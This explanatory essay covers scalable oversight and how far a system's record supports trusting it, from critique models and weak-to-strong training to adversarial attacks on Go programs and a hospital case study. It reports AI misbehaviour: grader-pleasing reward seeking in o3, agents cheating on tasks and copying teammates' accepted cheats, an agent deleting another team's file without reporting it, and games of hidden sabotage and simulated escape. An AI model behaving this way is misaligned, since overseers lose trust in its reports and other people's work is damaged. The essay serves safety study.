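In the simplest form of help, a model lists the flaws it sees in an answer and a person decides which are real. This assumes that confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, which is often true. A programmer might take an hour to find a bug but can confirm it in a minute once someone supplies an input that crashes the program. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. It caught many bugs but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone.

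A single critique may be nearly as useful as a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, without rebuttals, the judge did about as well. Nobody had trained the models in that experiment to mislead the judge, and rebuttals might matter more against a model that had learned to do so. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, an extra round in which the solver replied to the critic made up for a weaker judge.

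A critique can only help with flaws the judge can recognise. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. An answer that survives criticism may be right, or it may contain an error the critic missed or couldn't explain.

In *prover-verifier* training, developers try to make the answers themselves easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They repeated three steps:

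1. A small model, the verifier, learns from problems with known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The prover also learns, under separate instructions, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and the verifier trains on these in the next round.

People with little time to read became better at judging the prover's solutions as training went on. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check, but the model trained to write checkable solutions was somewhat less accurate. The method relies on solutions that are easy for a small model to check also being easy for a person to check, and it needs an answer key to train the verifier. On harder problems without a key, developers would have to hope that the model keeps writing checkable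 solutions.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-strong* training doesn't help the judge at all. A weak supervisor labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model already has a good grasp of the task from pretraining, it may work out what the supervisor was trying to label and ignore the mistakes. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

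PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on the true ones, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A model that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 and found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, performed language tasks at close to the level of GPT-3.5. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

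AI agents have since found better ways to do this. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed training methods, ran the experiments and tried again, and the agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, nine agents working in parallel reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat data after a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

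The agents could improve their PGR because the experimenters had the true labels needed to calculate it. Nobody can calculate it for a task beyond everyone's ability. Human mistakes may also be harder for a strong model to ignore than a small model's mistakes. If supervisors mislabel examples at random, the strong model can treat the mistakes as noise. If supervisors always prefer the confident answer to the correct one, the strong model can learn that preference perfectly, and its predictions will then match their labels better than the correct answers would.

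### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent trying to get past it. They gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent, so the usual Elo formula gives the guard's chance of winning. A guard 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. Next they asked how a model's skill at the game, E, depends on its general capability, g. They used a line with a flat section at each end:

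- E = E₁ when g is below g₁, because the model can't yet play the game.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

The slope α can differ between guards and opponents, and this difference determines which side benefits as models improve. In a game where the opponent hides sabotage in a computer program, more capable models improved more as saboteurs than as guards, though mainly because more of their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better. In debate, performance improved with capability for judges but not for debaters.

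The researchers expressed general capability on the same kind of scale by using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The table gives their estimated success rates when the system is 400 points more capable than the initial guard.

| Game | What the guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
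| Backdoor code | detect sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who picks between two sides at random is right half the time, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

These figures already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Whether the extra steps help depends on the game. Suppose every point of general capability adds one point of skill on both sides, and a guard has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal capability. Against a system 400 points more capable, the guard succeeds 50% of the time in one step. With a model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Adding a third step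 lowers the overall chance to 56%. If the guard starts with no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the guard will probably lose at every step.

The calculation assumes that a model that passes one check can then be trusted as a guard for the next. The ratings from Chatbot Arena are also of little use for judging systems far more capable than people, since people cast the votes.

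### Judging research

Developers would like AI systems to take over some of the research on making AI safe, but much of that research has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least recognise a good research proposal. Ten safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark contains 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

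Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

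The answer key is a more serious limitation, because it records which projects researchers prefer, not which would succeed. Before any discussion, one researcher's preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the most confident judgments. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Today's models probably do score low because of poor judgment, given their sensitivity to order, but the benchmark couldn't identify a superhuman judge of research.

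AI systems do much better when an experiment produces a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate program wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, using computing power about 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing the next experiment is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper, and it also comes with feedback, because a researcher who picks a bad experiment soon sees a bad result.

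In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the same advantage. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and *sycophancy*, agreeing with whatever the user believes. Public benchmarks already measured each fault. The agents proposed a training method, saw its scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden for each fault, and the agents' top method improved the score on all ten.

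For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, according to Anthropic, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the human researchers never saw any results, so they couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the highest of 150 noisy measurements overstates how well the method works. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure and refine the methods that agents find.

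This division of labour leaves people with the part hardest to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. An agent that improves a benchmark score has done what its developers asked, but somebody still has to judge whether good scores mean that the next system is safe. No experiment can answer that question before developers use the system.

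### Teaching the human judge

One could also try to make the judges better instead of giving them a helper. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to ideas in its chess play, and discarded any that a weaker program couldn't learn from examples or that were already common in human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and attempted a new set. All four did better on the new set.

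Four players are too few to separate the effect of the ideas from the effect of practice at that kind of puzzle. The test also counted AlphaZero's move as the right one, so it measured whether grandmasters had learned to agree with the program. This is usually safe in chess, because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is, but a doctor who learned to agree with a diagnostic program would also learn its mistakes. The researchers also kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn, which left out any that may be too hard to teach, and a human judge would need the most help with those.

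Minkyu Shin and colleagues looked for learning on a larger scale in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They used a strong Go program to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after AlphaGo's victories, and players tried more moves that had not appeared in earlier games.

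The interpretation is disputed, because professionals now study openings with programs much like the one that scored their moves. A player who memorises the first 30 moves of an opening that a program rates highly will score well on those moves without understanding Go any better. Researchers could check this by scoring only moves from later in the game, which players are unlikely to have memorised. To find out whether training with programs makes people better judges, they could show professionals a mixture of a program's brilliant moves and its blunders, without its evaluations, and ask which are which.

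## How far a good record supports trust in the next answer

Even a well-trained judge with good help can check only some of a system's answers. For the rest, people usually rely on its record. They reason that if the system was right wherever anyone could check it, it is probably right where nobody can. Patients reason this way about surgeons, and it is often sensible. Burden argues that the point of all evaluation is to predict how a system will do later.

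Predicting the next answer from a good record can go wrong if the unchecked cases are unlike the checked ones. It can also go wrong if the system has a fault too rare to have appeared yet but severe enough to outweigh all its good answers, or if the system is optimizing for something that produces the right answer only where someone can check.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

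(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the figure of 300 million miles for a driverless fleet came from it. If even one or two failures occur, the tester needs noticeably more trials to show the same limit.

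| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate rather than a best guess. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out that if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on the next trial after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2). After 3,000 clean trials, this best guess is about 1 in 3,000, while the rule of three only excludes rates above 1 in 1,000. The best guess is enough for choosing between two restaurants, but someone who has to rule out a disaster needs the limit.

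Rare failures can matter more than everything else a system does. Suppose each use of a program saves an hour of work, but one use in 10,000 causes damage that takes 20,000 hours to repair. On average, each use saves one hour and adds two hours of repairs. Someone who tried the program 1,000 times would still have a 90% chance of seeing no damage.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who asks 300 questions in 100 wordings each appears to have 30,000 clean trials. If the system always answers the different wordings of a question alike, the tester has only 300, and the limit is 1 in 100.

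The rule also doesn't apply when new cases come from a different mix than the checked ones. People can check easy questions more readily than hard ones, so the checked answers are seldom a random sample. Suppose people can check 90% of a system's answers and all of those are right, but a fifth of the rest are wrong. Then 2% of all its answers are wrong, and checking finds none of them. Burden adds that the number of tests needed to cover a task grows exponentially with the number of ways its cases can vary. If patients differ in five ways, with ten possibilities for each, there are 100,000 kinds of patient, and adding a sixth way raises that to a million.

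### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, since 2019, and its record would have satisfied almost anyone. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

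The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has made. KataGo has plenty of chances to save the ring and doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. That estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring, so a user who relied on it would have had no warning.

According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is "simple enough to be replicated by an amateur human player". One member of the team, a strong player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of online games without computer help. This player even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

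The attacking program beats KataGo but is otherwise so weak at Go that amateurs beat it. KataGo, in turn, beats professionals, who beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, so KataGo's rating did not reveal the weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new Go program on a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, in case the fault lay in KataGo's type of network. They then tested each defence against a newly trained attacker.

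| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences stopped every attack, although they did make attacks harder. A defended program almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to a variation that a human player would have handled as easily as the original attack. In *Beyond the Board*, a discussion of the results, KataGo's developer points out that there are enormously many kinds of ring position. A program that learns them one at a time may never learn them all. These tests date from 2024, so current programs may do better.

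For someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, the weakness hardly matters, because such positions almost never arise unless a player aims for them. The record is misleading when something selects the cases where the system is weak. An opponent does this deliberately, and so does a fraudster who tries one false invoice after another until a program approves one. It can also happen unintentionally. If doctors consult a program only about patients who puzzle them, its record on all patients will overstate its accuracy on the ones they ask about.

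### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Language models can fail in unexpected places even without an opponent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right on sixteen attempts, four per variant.

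The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They got all sixteen attempts right 86% of the time on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all sixteen attempts right only 61% of the time. The best models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions, which they get wrong repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four attempts and 97.9% on at least one, so asking it the same question again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

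Asking a slightly different question would have exposed more failures. Among the top twelve models, most question families with any failures had them on only one of the four variants. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total, even though reviewers had confirmed that all four followed the same logic. Two cases that look alike to a person may therefore be quite different for a model, so its success on one may not be a good reason to trust it on the other.

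People's sense of difficulty is also a poor guide to which questions a model will get right. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

The 86% doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. People who answered one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time. If their mistakes on the variants were independent, they would get all four right on a single attempt about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that earlier models had failed, so models probably have a lower failure rate on everyday questions.

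### Systems that aim at the score

A system with no rare faults could still have learned the wrong goal. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated program, scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's answers will look the same either way.

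Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They used two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other copy on documents that reversed those preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

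The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 points to 78 over the course of training, so the model's behavior had come to depend much more on what the grader rewards. The same tendency rose overall on a set of 14 coding tests, though the amount varied by test. These versions of o3 were never products, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but not how common the problem is in models that people use.

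A system that optimizes for its score is least reliable on questions where the grader can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. If the grader accepts only correct answers, the system has to find one to get the reward. But if the grader also accepts convincing wrong answers, the system can give one of those instead, which may be easier to produce. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when their model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

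More checking of the same kind doesn't show whether a system aims at the truth or at the score. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that a system aims at the score, and it then answers 30,000 checkable questions correctly. Both kinds of system would do this, so the chance is still one in ten. If a score-seeking system is wrong on half of the questions that graders can't judge, and a truth-seeking system is wrong on none, the expected error rate on those questions is 5%, and another 30,000 correct answers to checkable questions won't change it. Models may also detect that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

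AI models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

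Even the lowest of these rates is weak evidence about new situations. An agent that cheated in none of 25 scenarios could, by the rule of three, still cheat in up to about 12% of other scenarios like them. Testers can also count only the cheating they detect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

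An agent's behaviour can also change with its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that the organiser would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have learned little from their good record about how they would behave as a team.

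### Trust in computation that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in 2009 that people often can't follow a system's reasoning, which they might want to do when its record can't settle whether to trust its next answer. He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to whether to believe its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the limits of the human mind mean that person could never know all of this. A climate simulation that takes trillions of steps is essentially opaque, although people wrote every line of its code.

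A proof checker can confirm a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, but nothing comparable exists for a neural network's answers. A computer could recheck every multiplication and addition that produced a network's medical diagnosis, but this would not show whether the diagnosis is right.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied in 2018 that people can have good reason to trust an opaque process. They built on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Their version, *computational reliabilism*, lists four kinds of evidence that a computation is reliable: tests of whether the program meets its specification and matches the real world, checks that its results hold when the assumptions change, the past success or failure of similar methods, and expert judgement. Alex John London made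 a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

In 1998, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out an old problem for reliabilism. Any single result can be described as the product of many different processes, and these may differ in reliability. The same evaluation can be an instance of "KataGo evaluating a position", which is extremely reliable, and of "KataGo evaluating a large ring of stones", which is unreliable. Before 2022, nobody knew that the second description mattered. A reliabilist can answer that the narrower description was the right one all along, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide today whether to trust a result.

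Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, raised a practical objection in 2019. She argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple enough to follow, which are often just as accurate, and that explanations of opaque models can misrepresent what the models do. This is good advice where a simple model works as well, but nobody has built a champion-strength Go program that a person can follow, and the same may be true of programs that read scans.

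Durán and Formanek seem right that trust doesn't require understanding, since few people who trust aspirin understand how it works. But most of the evidence they list comes from cases that somebody could check. For cases nobody could check, reliabilism explains what would justify trust but doesn't provide that justification.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes learn what an opaque system is doing without following every step. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer of the network, but at the 26th layer a few *channels*, parts of the network that respond to particular patterns, behaved very differently. Training KataGo against the attack had changed the same channels.

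Such work could show that a program is using the wrong evidence even when its answers are right, which checking them against an answer key cannot do. But Wang and colleagues knew where to look because they already had the losing games. Finding the fault was also not enough to fix it, since KataGo kept losing to new attackers after its developer retrained it.

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it is incomplete. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have missed many of the cases where the models acted to please the grader.

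### A hospital's decision

Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that looks for lung cancer on chest scans. In a demonstration, the program disagrees with the hospital's specialists about several patients. The specialists think the program is wrong, and the company says the program is better than the specialists.

The hospital should begin with its own archive. It can run the program on 20,000 scans that are at least two years old and look up every patient in a cancer register. This puts nobody at risk, and the program's answers can't have affected anyone's treatment. The hospital must first make sure the company didn't train the program on these scans. It should also write down beforehand which results would lead to which decision.

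| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Cancer within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 300 |
| Program only | 400 | 60 |
| Specialists only | 200 | 20 |
| Neither | 18,900 | 10 |

Only the two middle rows help decide between the program and the specialists. Of the 80 cancers that just one side flagged, the program found 60. If the two were equally good at finding cancer, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in 10,000. The specialists were therefore wrong to dismiss the program. But it missed 20 cancers that they caught, so the company would be wrong to suggest that it replace them.

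The program is therefore best used as an extra reader. The hospital would find 60 more cancers but also get 340 more false alarms, or between five and six for each extra cancer. If the split had been 44 to 36, the hospital would have had no good reason to buy the program, because chance could easily produce that split.

A second test could still reverse the decision to buy, because the program might be relying on something other than the lungs. Højmark and colleagues mention a real pneumonia program that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. The hospital can cover the labels and everything else outside the chest, then run the program on the archive again. If it now finds only 25 of the 60 extra cancers, it was relying on clues that may disappear with the next scanner, and the hospital should refuse it.

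If the program passes, specialists should record their own reading of each new scan before they see the program's. Otherwise they may start to copy it, and the hospital will no longer be able to tell which reading was right. The program's record also applies only to the version the hospital tested, so the hospital should rerun the archive test after an update.

If the 390 cancers included 60 of a fast-growing type and the program caught all 60, it could still miss up to 5% of cancers of that type, by the rule of three. The archive also cannot show whether finding the extra cancers helps patients, which would take a randomised trial with longer follow-up than the Swedish one.

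The next time the program flags a scan that the specialists consider clear, nobody will know at first who is right. Based on the archive, the chance of cancer is 60 in 400, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. That is high enough to justify another scan, but far too low to justify removing part of a lung.
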